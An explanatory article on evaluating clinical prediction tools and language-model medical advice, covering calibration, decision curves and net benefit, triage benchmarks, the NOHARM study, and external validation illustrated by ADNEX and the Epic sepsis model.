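A decision curve for ADNEX starts from each woman's predicted risk. A language model that reads a patient's notes and answers "refer" or "reassure" may give no risk, so a woman with a 12% risk of cancer and one with an 80% risk can get the same answer. The answer depends on a hidden threshold, so surgeons cannot apply their own as they can with ADNEX. If a safer operation later lowers the right threshold, a hospital with a risk model can just change its cut-off, but one with the language model has to check whether the model's advice still suits the new threshold.

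Without predicted risks, evaluators cannot check an advisor's calibration, and they have only a single point on its ROC curve. For tools that show users only a yes or a no, McKinney and colleagues recommend prioritizing sensitivity, specificity and similar measures over the AUROC, and fixing the cut-off before the study begins.

### Confidence in an answer and risk of the event

Developers can ask a model how confident it is, but the percentage is usually the probability that its answer is correct. A treatment decision depends on the probability that the patient has the event, which can be very different. If a woman has a 10% risk of cancer and the threshold for referral is 2%, referral is clearly right. A model could be 99% confident in the answer "refer" even though she probably does not have cancer.

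Perfect calibration does not solve this. Suppose a model labels 100 women "cancer" and 100 women "no cancer" in each of two hypothetical clinics, always with 90% confidence. In both clinics, 180 of the 200 answers are correct, so the model's confidence matches its accuracy exactly.

| | "Cancer" answers that are correct | "No cancer" answers that are correct | Actual risk after "no cancer" |
|---|---|---|---|
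| Clinic A | 80 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0% |
| Clinic B | 100 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 20% |

A clinician who reads "no cancer, 90% confident" would reasonably infer a 10% risk and, with a treatment threshold of 15%, leave the woman untreated. This decision would be correct in clinic A but not in clinic B. Checking calibration separately for each answer would reveal the difference. For a yes/no question about the event, it would also solve the problem, because the risk after "no cancer" is then 100% minus the confidence.

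A model's confidence in its answer is harder to use when a question has many possible answers. A model might answer "muscle strain" with 80% confidence for two patients with chest pain. The remaining 20% could be almost entirely other harmless causes for the first patient and mostly heart attack for the second. Both confidence figures can be correct, but only the second patient needs urgent tests. To guide that decision, a developer should ask the model for the probability of a heart attack and test its answers like any other predicted risk.

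### How well calibrated stated confidence is

Stated confidence is often badly calibrated even as a measure of correctness. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) asked two small models multiple-choice questions about medical images and had them state their confidence in each answer. The table shows the results for one, MedGemma-4B, before and after training to improve its confidence estimates. The AUROC here measures whether correct answers received higher confidence than wrong ones.

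| Question set | Correct before training | Calibration error (ECE), before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 71% | 0.146, 0.184 | 0.63, 0.93 |
| PMC-VQA | 46% | 0.445, 0.097 | 0.53, 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA | 24% | 0.656, 0.184 | 0.49, 0.51 |

Before training, the model correctly answered about 71% of the questions in the easiest set and 24% in the hardest, but its average stated confidence, inferred from these errors, was roughly 85% to 90% on all three sets. On the hardest set, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

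Senoglu and colleagues trained the model by having it attempt each question ten times and using the share of correct attempts as the target for its confidence. They included versions with the image blacked out or the wrong options replaced, so that the model would learn to lower its confidence when evidence was missing. On OmniMedVQA, the source of all the training questions, the calibration error rose slightly, but the model became much better at separating right from wrong answers. A rival method, SteerConf, had a far lower calibration error there (0.050) but an AUROC of only 0.69, because it gave most answers a confidence close to the model's average accuracy.

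The gains on unfamiliar questions were smaller than the fall in calibration error suggests. On MedXpertQA, the trained model's Brier score was 0.257. It would have had a better (lower) score of about 0.18 if it had stated 23% confidence, its actual accuracy, for every answer. Both models are far smaller than today's best, so the size of these errors may not carry over to newer systems. The same method of checking still applies to those systems, but it requires more than one set of questions, because a model can look well calibrated on a set whose difficulty happens to match its usual confidence.

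### The net benefit of yes/no advice

A yes/no recommendation has one sensitivity and one specificity. The net benefit formula uses the share of patients who are true positives, which is sensitivity × π, where π is the prevalence, and the share who are false positives, which is (1 − specificity) × (1 − π). Evaluators can therefore calculate the net benefit of the advice at any threshold. The advice stays the same across thresholds, and only the weight of the false positives changes.

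For example, Liu and colleagues asked four language models to classify women's diabetes risk as high or low. Of the 768 women in this public dataset, 268 (35%) had diabetes. The table combines that prevalence with the models' reported sensitivity and specificity when the prompt included nothing about the consequences of errors. Net benefit is in true positives per 1,000 women, and flagging no one has a net benefit of 0.

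| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Net benefit at 5% | At 10% | At 20% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 98% | 28% | 317 | 290 | 225 | −127 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% | 49% | 290 | 270 | 224 | −25 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 95% | 38% | 310 | 287 | 231 | −72 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93% | 47% | 306 | 286 | 238 | −21 |
| Flag every woman | 100% | 0% | 315 | 277 | 186 | −302 |

At a threshold of 5%, three of the four models do worse than flagging every woman, and at 50%, all four do worse than flagging no one. A clinic could reject the models at these thresholds without seeing a probability.

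The same figures also show which balances of harms the advice suits. About 12% of the women whom Llama-3.1-8B labelled low risk had diabetes, as did about 48% of those it labelled high risk. By the two conditions in the previous section, following its advice beats both simple policies only at thresholds between 12% and 48%, which correspond to considering a missed case between 1.1 and 7.6 times as bad as a false alarm. For Qwen-2.5-7B the thresholds range from 4% to 42%, so a missed case can be up to 26 times as bad.

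This range also depends on how common diabetes is among the clinic's patients. If Llama-3.1-8B kept the same sensitivity and specificity where only 10% of women had diabetes, its advice would be worth following at thresholds between about 3% and 16%. A clinic with a threshold of 30% would then do better to ignore the advice, although that threshold was well inside the range when 35% of women had diabetes.

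A range is less informative than a single threshold, and one pair of sensitivity and specificity values cannot narrow the range much. Liu and colleagues give a formula that would narrow it. On the curve of sensitivity against the false-positive rate, the best point for a given decision is where the slope equals the ratio of treatment harm to treatment benefit, divided by the odds of the event. The slope cannot be estimated from one point, so an evaluator has to make the model more or less cautious, for example by telling it that missed cases are worse, and record how sensitivity and the false-positive rate change.

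### Telling a model how bad each error is

If language models responded correctly to such instructions, each hospital could type in its own balance of harms. Liu and colleagues tested whether the models do. For example, a woman with a 20% risk should be rated "low" if a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm (a threshold of 33%) and "high" if it is 20 times as bad (a threshold of about 5%).

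In each prompt, Liu and colleagues described one woman by eight facts, including her age, blood glucose and body mass index, and asked the model for one word, HIGH or LOW. They also stated how bad a missed case was relative to a false alarm. They used 11 ratios, in which the two errors were equally bad or either one was 2, 3, 5, 10 or 20 times as bad as the other. They worded the instruction in three ways. In the original, they compared "the cost of a false negative" with that of a false positive. In one variant, they called missing a patient so many times "as costly" as flagging one, and in the other they called a missed diagnosis so many times "more serious than an unnecessary alert". For every prompt, they recorded the probability that the model gave each word.

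They first looked for the necessary information inside the models. For each layer, they averaged the internal activations over women with diabetes and over women without it, then ranked other women by where they fell on the line between the two averages. At the best layer, this ranking had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.83, about the same as conventional classifiers achieve on these data. A similar method recovered which error the prompt described as worse, though this is weaker evidence in the early layers because the prompts also differ in wording.

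The models mostly failed to combine the two pieces of information. Raising the cost of a missed case from 2 to 20 should make HIGH more probable, and raising the cost of a false alarm from 2 to 20 should make it less probable. A combination of model and wording passed if the probability moved in the right direction for most patients both times. Only 2 of the 12 combinations passed, both using the original wording with one of the two larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B. Across all five cost ratios on each side, the answers were also in roughly the right order for 78% of patients with Llama and 85% with Qwen.

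Several of the failures look like a response to the size of the number, regardless of which error it described. With the original wording, larger numbers pushed Llama-3.1-8B towards HIGH whether they made missed cases or false alarms more harmful. Qwen-2.5-32B passed with the original wording, so a hospital that tested only that wording would have missed its failure when the prompt described a missed diagnosis as "more serious". Raising the number from 2-fold to 20-fold should then have made HIGH more probable, but it made HIGH less probable for 766 of the 768 women.

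The count of two depends partly on which ratios are compared. When Liu and colleagues compared ratios of 10 and 2 instead of 20 and 2, Llama-3.1-70B's answers shifted in the right direction with all three wordings. But passing doesn't show much, because neither test measures whether the answers shift by the right amount. A model's answers could shift slightly in the right direction for every patient while the model still applied a threshold far from the one the hospital asked for.

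These models are small and older than today's best, and they had to answer in one word without reasoning first. Both passes came from the larger models, so current systems may well do better. The study covers one dataset and one disease, and is better evidence that such a test is needed than of how a current model would perform on it. Until a model passes, it is safer to ask it only for a risk and apply the threshold outside the model, where the hospital can see and change the threshold.

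### Producing a risk with a language model's help

*Cite What You Explore* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system along these lines, called BAR. It predicts whether a patient leaving hospital will receive a first diagnosis of one of eight conditions, such as heart failure or stroke, within 30, 90 or 365 days. A language model searches a large network of medical facts for links between the patient's existing diagnoses and the condition. A separate neural network then calculates the risk from the patient's record and the links the language model selected. The language model's written reasoning affects the risk only through those links.

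Because BAR outputs a number, Chen and colleagues could test it with the methods of the previous two sections. Its raw risks were poorly calibrated. On MIMIC-III, an American database of hospital records, they differed from a smoothed calibration curve by an average of 2.7 percentage points, even though the conditions occurred in only 1.3% to 3.5% of cases, depending on the period. Recalibration on a separate group of patients from the same database reduced the gap to 0.6 points. On the newer MIMIC-IV, the gap fell from 3.3 to 0.9 points.

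After recalibration, BAR had a higher net benefit than reviewing every patient, using a model based only on the hospital record, or using a rival system with a language model. This held in all 18 combinations of database, period and threshold. For one-year predictions on MIMIC-IV at a threshold of 6.5%, BAR's net benefit was 36.3 true positives per 1,000 patients, compared with 26.7 for the record-only model and 2.6 for reviewing everyone. Compared with the record-only model, the searches add the equivalent of one true positive for about every 104 patients. At a threshold of 2%, they add one for about every 360.

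Chen and colleagues placed their thresholds below, near and above the average frequency of the conditions, without deriving them from the harms and benefits of a review. The results therefore show that BAR is better than the alternatives over a range of thresholds, but not that this range includes the threshold a clinic would use.

### Triage advice and the harm of each error

Triage advice usually has more than two levels, and errors in one direction are more dangerous than errors in the other. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool in January 2026. They wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether someone had played down the symptoms. The tool had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor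 within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department.

In half of the cases, three physicians had agreed that only one level was right. In those cases, the tool chose too low a level in 33 of 64 responses about emergencies (52%) and too high a level in 83 of 128 responses about patients who could stay at home (65%). Most of the responses that were too high meant an unneeded appointment, and none sent the patient to an emergency department.

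Overall accuracy hid the more dangerous error, which was recommending too low a level of care in an emergency. When the description included test results and examination findings, accuracy rose from 55% to 78%, mainly because the tool sent far fewer patients with minor problems to a doctor. But in emergencies, it recommended too low a level of care in 18 of 32 responses, compared with 15 of 32 without that information, a difference well within chance.

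The 52% figure comes from only two medical scenarios. The tool underestimated the urgency of a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. It made no such error in 128 responses in a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. Across all six scenarios, it made 33 errors in 192 responses, or 17%. Neither percentage estimates how often the tool misses emergencies in actual use, because that depends on which emergencies its users have. The study is stronger evidence that the tool has a specific weakness with conditions whose urgency comes from how the illness is developing than it is of any overall error rate.

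Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* that the test resembled an exam, because the tool had to pick one of four letters and could not ask clarifying questions, as a chatbot might in a real conversation. They tested five leading models and blame the format for the failures. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that a forced choice leaves out hedged advice such as "go to hospital if this gets worse". The objection is reasonable, but patients eventually have to go to hospital or stay home, and hedged advice leaves that choice to them. A better test would allow a conversation and then record what the patient would do.

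Later results for other models are better, though not directly comparable. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models on questions about breathing problems. In 50 high-risk responses per model, ChatGPT-5.5 advised too little urgency in 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. Across all 150 responses per model, each of the three advised too much urgency in 5% to 7%.

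Evaluators could calculate net benefit for triage by treating each boundary between levels as a separate yes/no decision. The threshold for sending someone to the emergency department would be low, since a missed emergency can be fatal. Evaluators would also need to know what share of real users have an emergency, which they cannot learn from invented cases.

### Plans with many possible actions

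Net benefit is impractical when the advice is a full management plan. It assumes one action and one event, but a plan might include a blood test, a drug, a referral and a warning about symptoms. Ten optional actions make 1,024 possible plans, before counting doses. The value of one action also often depends on the others. For example, if either of two antibiotics would work, prescribing one removes the need for the other.

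In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) instead judge each action separately. They based 100 cases on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and listed 4,249 possible actions across the cases. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means that leaving the action out could harm the patient, and a rating of 3 or less means that taking it could. The further the rating is from 5, the more severe the potential harm. In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had reacted severely to an infusion of the drug nivolumab. A weaker answer was to give her the next dose with precautions, while a stronger one was to stop the drug and refer her to an allergy specialist.

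Among 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. Every model did better than a plan of doing nothing, which had a potentially severe error in 37% of cases and serves the same purpose as the line for treating no one on a decision curve. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which a count of wrong statements would have missed.

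Wu and colleagues warn against interpreting the rates as the frequency of harm in real care. An omitted blood test harms the patient only if the clinician also fails to order it, so the rates describe what could happen if clinicians treated each plan as complete. The automatic grader also often counted an action as omitted when the answer implied it without stating it.

Their main score is a version of F1 that gives a mild error a weight of 1, a moderate error 8 and a severe error 24. Suppose a case calls for four actions, where omitting the first would be a severe error and omitting any of the other three would be a mild one. A plan with only the last three actions covers 75% of the actions but has a weighted recall of 3 / 27, or 11%. A plan with only the first covers 25% but has a weighted recall of 24 / 27, or 89%.

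This corrects one of F1's faults, that it ignores how serious each error is. But Wu and colleagues chose the weights because small changes to them had little effect on the ranking of models, not because anyone judged one severe omission to be as bad as 24 mild ones. The stable ranking is useful to a hospital choosing between models, since it suggests that small disagreements about the weights would not affect the choice. But it does not give the score a meaning in terms of patients, whereas the decision threshold gives net benefit such a meaning.

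*IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm of omissions from 0 to 4. On one question about reducing the harm of a risky behaviour, GPT-5.2 scored 4 and four of the other five models scored 1, although many of the benchmark's scores come from a single response. For lists such as possible diagnoses, McKinney and colleagues mention the Tversky index, which measures overlap with a reference list and lets evaluators penalise missing items more than wrong additions.

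Physicians have limited time, which constrains all such tests. In NOHARM, language models checked whether a plan contained each action, and they agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other (kappa of 0.80 and 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement). Physicians still decided how harmful each error was. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes giving that judgement to a panel of language models. This would be much cheaper, but Liu and colleagues found that smaller models handled this value judgement badly. McKinney and colleagues advise checking a sample of such grades against human reviewers and using a grader from a different family than the models under test, because models can favour their own family's answers.

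Software agents that work in several steps, such as searching records and then ordering tests, can make errors along the way that may not show in a rating of the final plan. Fan and colleagues reviewed 557 studies of medical agents and found that most still emphasised accuracy, AUROC or F1, while fewer checked whether the agent used its tools correctly or recovered from mistakes.

Net benefit can still be calculated for part of a plan. For example, whether to send a patient to the emergency department is a yes/no decision, even within a page of advice. An evaluator can extract that recommendation from each plan, compare it with what later happened to the patients, and calculate net benefit at the thresholds clinicians consider reasonable. For the rest of the plan, experts can rate what they expect to be harmful, as in NOHARM, but only a trial can show whether patients do better.

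## External validation and transfer to new hospitals and populations

A calibration curve or a net benefit figure describes how a tool performed on one group of patients, but a hospital considering the tool needs to know how it will perform on the hospital's own patients. *Transportability* is how well performance carries over to new patients, and it can be poor even for widely used products. Epic Systems, an American health records company, reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A later study of nine hospitals found AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72 (cited in Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026, *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*).

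### Internal and external validation

*Internal validation* estimates how a model will perform in new patients from the population its development data came from. Developers hold back a random part of the data for testing, or refit the model many times on resampled data. The main purpose is to detect overfitting. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that performance often looks excellent in the development data but is much lower in separate data, even from the same population.

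*External validation* tests the finished model on patients from another time, place or type of setting:

- *Temporal validation* uses later patients, often from the same hospitals. The test of ADNEX on 894 women is one example.
- *Geographical validation* uses patients from other hospitals, as in the Innsbruck test of the coronary model.
- *Domain validation* uses a different type of care or patient. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, took a sepsis model from Duke Health, an academic system, and tested it in the emergency departments of a community provider.

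Randomly splitting one hospital's records doesn't test whether a model will work at another hospital. The two halves come from the same years, wards, laboratory and doctors, so they differ only by chance. Suppose doctors at one hospital order a lactate test almost only when they already suspect sepsis. A model built there will learn that a lactate order predicts sepsis, and the same pattern will appear in the held-back half of the records. At a hospital that orders lactate for every emergency admission, the order doesn't help predict which of those patients have sepsis. Splitting a larger set of records from the first hospital would not reveal the problem.

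Developers with data from several hospitals can use *internal–external validation*. They build the model on data from all but one hospital, test it on the remaining one, and repeat this until each hospital has been the test site. The results show how much performance varies between hospitals, although the hospitals may still share a country, records system and time period.

### What changes between populations

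Populations differ in several ways, and each affects different measures. The table gives the usual effect of each difference when the others stay the same.

| What differs | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| Prevalence, for reasons the model does not capture | Predicted risks are too low or too high on average, which changes the calibration intercept. Positive predictive value and net benefit change, but the AUROC does not. |
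| Case mix (the mixture of patients by age, severity and other predictors) | The AUROC, sensitivity and specificity change. Calibration can stay correct. |
| The link between predictors and the event | The calibration slope and AUROC change, usually for the worse. |
| How staff measure and record data | Any measure can change, depending on which data are affected. |
| Treatment policy | Predicted risks are too high where treatment prevents more events. |

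A change in case mix can lower the AUROC even if every predicted risk is correct. Suppose that half of an emergency department's patients have a 2% risk and the other half a 40% risk. A model that predicts each patient's risk correctly has an AUROC of 0.79. On a ward where half the patients have a 20% risk and half a 40% risk, the same model still predicts every risk correctly, but its AUROC is 0.62 because the patients' risks are closer together, which makes the patients harder to rank.

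Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found this pattern within one group of hospitals. For predicting sepsis within eight hours, Epic's newer model had an AUROC of 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. When each hospital visit was counted once, the AUROC was 0.89 for all patients but 0.75 for those admitted through the emergency department. The overall figure was higher largely because 68% of the patients went home from the emergency department, and very few of them had sepsis.

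The link between a predictor and the event can also change. CA125, the blood marker in ADNEX, rises in endometriosis as well as in cancer, so a high value is weaker evidence of cancer in a clinic that sees many women with endometriosis.

Recording practices matter because a model can use only the data that staff have entered by the time it calculates a score. Epic's newer sepsis model needs a blood count to give reliable scores in a patient's first hour, and hospitals differ in how quickly they can provide one.

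A model can be wrong about patients at a new hospital who are just as ill as those it was built on, because the hospital treats them differently. If the new hospital uses a treatment that prevents a third of deaths, patients with a predicted 15% risk of death will die at a rate of 10%. The model overestimates their risk, but this doesn't show that they need less treatment, because the treatment is what lowered the death rate. The tool's own alerts can change outcomes in the same way, as a later section discusses.

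### When prevalence rises from 5% to 20%

Suppose that a model comes from a hospital where 5% of patients have the event and moves to one where 20% do. The model gives a patient a risk of 10%. If the patient's test results and other characteristics are as strong a piece of evidence in the new hospital as in the old one, the correct risk follows from the rule for odds in the first section:

- A prevalence of 5% is odds of 1/19, and a risk of 10% is odds of 1/9. The patient's characteristics therefore multiplied the odds by (1/9) / (1/19), or 2.11.
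- A prevalence of 20% is odds of 1/4. Multiplying by 2.11 gives odds of 0.53, which is a risk of about 35%.

Every patient's odds rise by the same factor, 4.75, so the calibration intercept in the new hospital would be the logarithm of 4.75, or 1.56. The AUROC would be unchanged. A clinician with a 10% threshold who accepted the model's stated risks would not treat any patient with a stated risk between 2.3% and 10%, although these patients' actual risks would be between 10% and 35%.

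This calculation assumes that patients with the event have the same mix of characteristics in both hospitals, and that the same is true of patients without it. The assumption fails if the event is more common in the new hospital because its patients are older. If the model already includes age, a stated 10% may be correct, and raising it to 35% would cause overtreatment. The assumption also fails if the new hospital sees earlier, milder disease that is harder to detect, or defines the event more loosely.

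The average predicted risk in the new hospital helps distinguish these situations. If it is also about 20%, the predictions already account for the higher prevalence. If it is well below 20%, the predicted risks are too low on average, though we can't tell from the average alone whether every patient needs the same correction.

ADNEX accounts for part of the difference between hospitals, because one of its nine predictors is whether the woman is at a cancer centre. Two women with identical scans and blood tests therefore get different predicted risks at different types of hospital. *Validation of models to diagnose ovarian cancer* (Van Calster, Valentin and colleagues, 2020) compared six ways of identifying ovarian cancer in 17 centres. ADNEX was among the best calibrated, but its calibration still varied between centres, as did that of all the other models.

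### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. The model scores every patient every 15 minutes, and hospitals choose the score that triggers an alert. Researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation in 2021. The model's AUROC was 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which (7%) involved sepsis.

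At an alert score of 6, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and 12% of those alerts were correct. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time, about one in 38 patients with an alert.

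Sepsis occurred in 12.1% of stays with an alert and 5.4% of stays without one. Responding to the alerts was therefore better than assessing everyone or no one only within a narrow range, for staff willing to assess 8 to 18 patients to find one case. Staff willing to assess more would have done better to assess everyone, and staff willing to assess fewer would have done better to ignore the alerts.

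The change of hospital only partly explains the low AUROC. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic developed the model on cases billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and excluded scores generated after clinicians had acted. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition with little clinical meaning.

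Other studies suggest that the model's measured performance depends on both the definition of sepsis and the hospital. Dutta and colleagues cite one that identified sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. They also cite a study in which the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when researchers counted only predictions made before treatment began. Much of the model's apparent performance had come from patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis.

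The study of nine hospitals shows the effect of the hospital more clearly, because one research team tested the model at all of them. The model's AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals with the most sepsis (about 12% of stays), and 0.72 at both of the hospitals with the least (4.0% and 4.8%). The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish in sicker patients. Patel and colleagues combined the results from these hospitals with two Michigan studies and obtained an average AUROC of 0.65, which is of little use to a hospital that could be at either end of the range.

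Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can train on its own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 still used the original. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. To compare the systems, they found the score at which the model detected 60% of sepsis cases in each.

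| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that detects 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second version ranked patients better than the first at every site, where the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But the same score meant different things at different sites. If Michigan had used Emory's alert score of 37, it would have detected fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had a higher AUROC than Oregon but a lower positive predictive value, because sepsis was much less common at MetroHealth.

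The last row affects how to interpret the sensitivity. Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because the model had no reliable score for them. These patients made up 30% of all cases at Michigan, so a model that detects 60% of the remaining cases detects about 42% of the total.

False alarms also remained common. To catch one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts, depending on the site. All four health systems had trained the model on their own records, so the study does not show how it performs without local training.

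Local training did not make the scores accurate estimates of risk either. Dutta and colleagues tested the second version at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals, after it had been trained on about 250,000 earlier visits there. The model ran for five and a half months without showing clinicians its scores. A score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk, and no more than half of the flagged patients had sepsis at any score. The decision curve showed a net benefit only at low thresholds, where false alarms matter little.

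The same scores also gave different results under three official definitions of sepsis. The share of visits with sepsis was 2.9%, 1.2% and 2.0%, and the corresponding AUROCs were 0.89, 0.94 and 0.85. This spread in AUROC is almost as wide as the difference between Wong and colleagues' four health systems. If two hospitals haven't agreed on a definition, a difference between their AUROCs may therefore come from the definitions.

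### How usefulness varies between hospitals

Net benefit depends on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, all of which can vary between hospitals. *Random-effects meta-analysis of the clinical utility of tests and prediction models* (2018) introduces a method that analyses the three together. The method estimates average net benefit, the range to expect in a new hospital, and the probability that the tool will be useful there, meaning better than both treating everyone and treating no one. Usefulness varied between settings in both of the paper's examples, which were ear thermometers for detecting fever in children and a model for ovarian cancer.

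Barreñada, Ledger and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Head-to-head comparison of the RMI and ADNEX models* to compare ADNEX with the Risk of Malignancy Index (RMI), a simpler score from 1990 that several national guidelines still recommend. The decision was whether to refer a woman to a cancer centre, at a threshold of 10%. The table gives their results. It also includes a figure for referring everyone, calculated from the prevalence that their averages imply.

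| | Women who had surgery (about a third with cancer) | All women with an ovarian mass (about a fifth with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit of ADNEX | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Net benefit of RMI | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Net benefit of referring everyone | about 0.25 | about 0.11 |
| Chance that ADNEX is useful in a new centre | 96% | 99% |
| Chance that RMI is useful in a new centre | 15% | 58% |

RMI detects only 61% of cancers at the usual cut-off, so it is worse than referring everyone where a third of women have cancer. It does slightly better than referring everyone where only a fifth have cancer, because referring everyone then causes more unnecessary referrals. The comparison somewhat disadvantages RMI, since a lower cut-off would detect more cancers, but Barreñada and colleagues cite a study of 23 Italian centres in which ADNEX was more useful even when RMI used a lower cut-off.

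ADNEX's net benefit among women having surgery averaged 0.29, but in a new centre it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.70. Most of this range probably reflects differences in prevalence, which sets the maximum net benefit. *Relative utility* removes much of that effect by dividing the model's gain over the better simple policy by the gain that perfect predictions would achieve. For ADNEX it averaged 0.51, with a plausible range from −0.11 to 0.77, so in a few centres ADNEX could be worse than referring everyone.

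The evidence is weakest for the hospitals that make most referrals. Of the 11 studies that Barreñada and colleagues reviewed, eight took place only in cancer centres and none took place only in other hospitals. Ten included only women who later had surgery, although doctors decide about referral before anyone knows who will have surgery.

### What a validation can establish

Because of results like these, Van Calster and colleagues argue that there is no such thing as a validated prediction model. They reason that patients and measurement procedures differ between places and change over time, so a good result applies to the hospitals and years in the study. They want researchers to build fewer new models and test the promising ones in many more places, so that hospitals know how much performance varies.

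Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted validation*, object that researchers often test a model on whatever data are convenient. They propose the term "targeted validation" for testing a model in the population and setting where clinicians will use it. By this standard, another study of ADNEX in women having surgery at a cancer centre would provide little evidence about its value to a general hospital. But a model that a hospital builds for its own patients may not need external validation if the internal validation is sound and the sample is large.

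Other researchers would replace external validation with *recurring local validation*, in which each hospital tests a tool on its own patients before using it and repeats the test at intervals. They argue that passing a test on one or a few outside datasets does not show that a model will be safe or useful elsewhere.

These positions are partly compatible because they address different questions. A hospital choosing between ADNEX and RMI cannot test every product on the market, and results from 26 centres make ADNEX the obvious candidate. But the hospital cannot tell from those results whether it will be one of the few where ADNEX does not help. A hospital using Epic's second sepsis model has to test it locally to choose a sensible alert score.

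Cost is the most obvious objection to local validation. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without testing them, and a small hospital may have nobody who can run a test. But an untested tool can cause problems too. The first Epic model wrongly flagged about 19 hospital stays a day at Michigan. Hospitals can also share the work of designing a test. In Wong and colleagues' study, each health system analysed its own records by a common method and shared only the results.

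Small samples are a harder problem. The two smallest hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study had a combined 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months by one definition, and 31 by another. Researchers often recommend 200 cases for a calibration curve. Together, the two hospitals would need about 11 months to reach that number by the first definition and three years by the second, and each would need longer alone. The method from the 2018 paper partly solves this problem by estimating the probability that a tool will be useful given the prevalence in a new hospital. Even a small hospital can measure prevalence fairly well and take the likely range of sensitivity and specificity from larger studies. But it still would not learn whether something unusual about its own patients or records makes the tool fail.

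Repeated testing also tempts hospitals to refit the model after every disappointing result. If a hospital expects 25 events every three months and investigates whenever the actual number differs by more than 20%, chance alone would trigger an investigation more than a quarter of the time. Refitting to such fluctuations can make predictions worse, as Ebrahim's simulations showed for recalibration on 100 patients. It also produces a new model, to which the earlier test results no longer fully apply. A hospital can reduce this risk by deciding in advance how large and how certain an error must be before it changes anything. It should also look for the cause first, because a new laboratory machine or a change in coding may need a different remedy from a real change in the patients.

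### Language models in a new hospital

Language models have all of these problems and some of their own. A risk formula stays the same until someone changes it, but an outside company that supplies a hospital's language model may replace or adjust it, sometimes without notice. The hospital's test results are then for the old version. A contract that fixes the version helps, and so does having staff rerun a set of local cases after every change.

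The prompt is also part of the tool. Liu and colleagues found that rewording an instruction without changing its meaning can change a model's answers. A hospital that rewrites a vendor's prompt to suit its own forms should therefore retest the tool as if it were new.

Clinicians' notes vary more between hospitals than laboratory values do. Doctors use local abbreviations, and some departments use templates that list every symptom as absent unless someone edits them. A model that learned to rely on such statements at one hospital may make errors at another. Notes can also reveal what the doctor already thinks. Dutta and colleagues mention suspicion of infection as useful information that a language model could extract from notes to predict sepsis. That might improve the AUROC, but it risks repeating the main fault of Epic's first model, which predicted what clinicians had already noticed.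 Evaluators can check for this by using only notes written before anyone suspected the disease.

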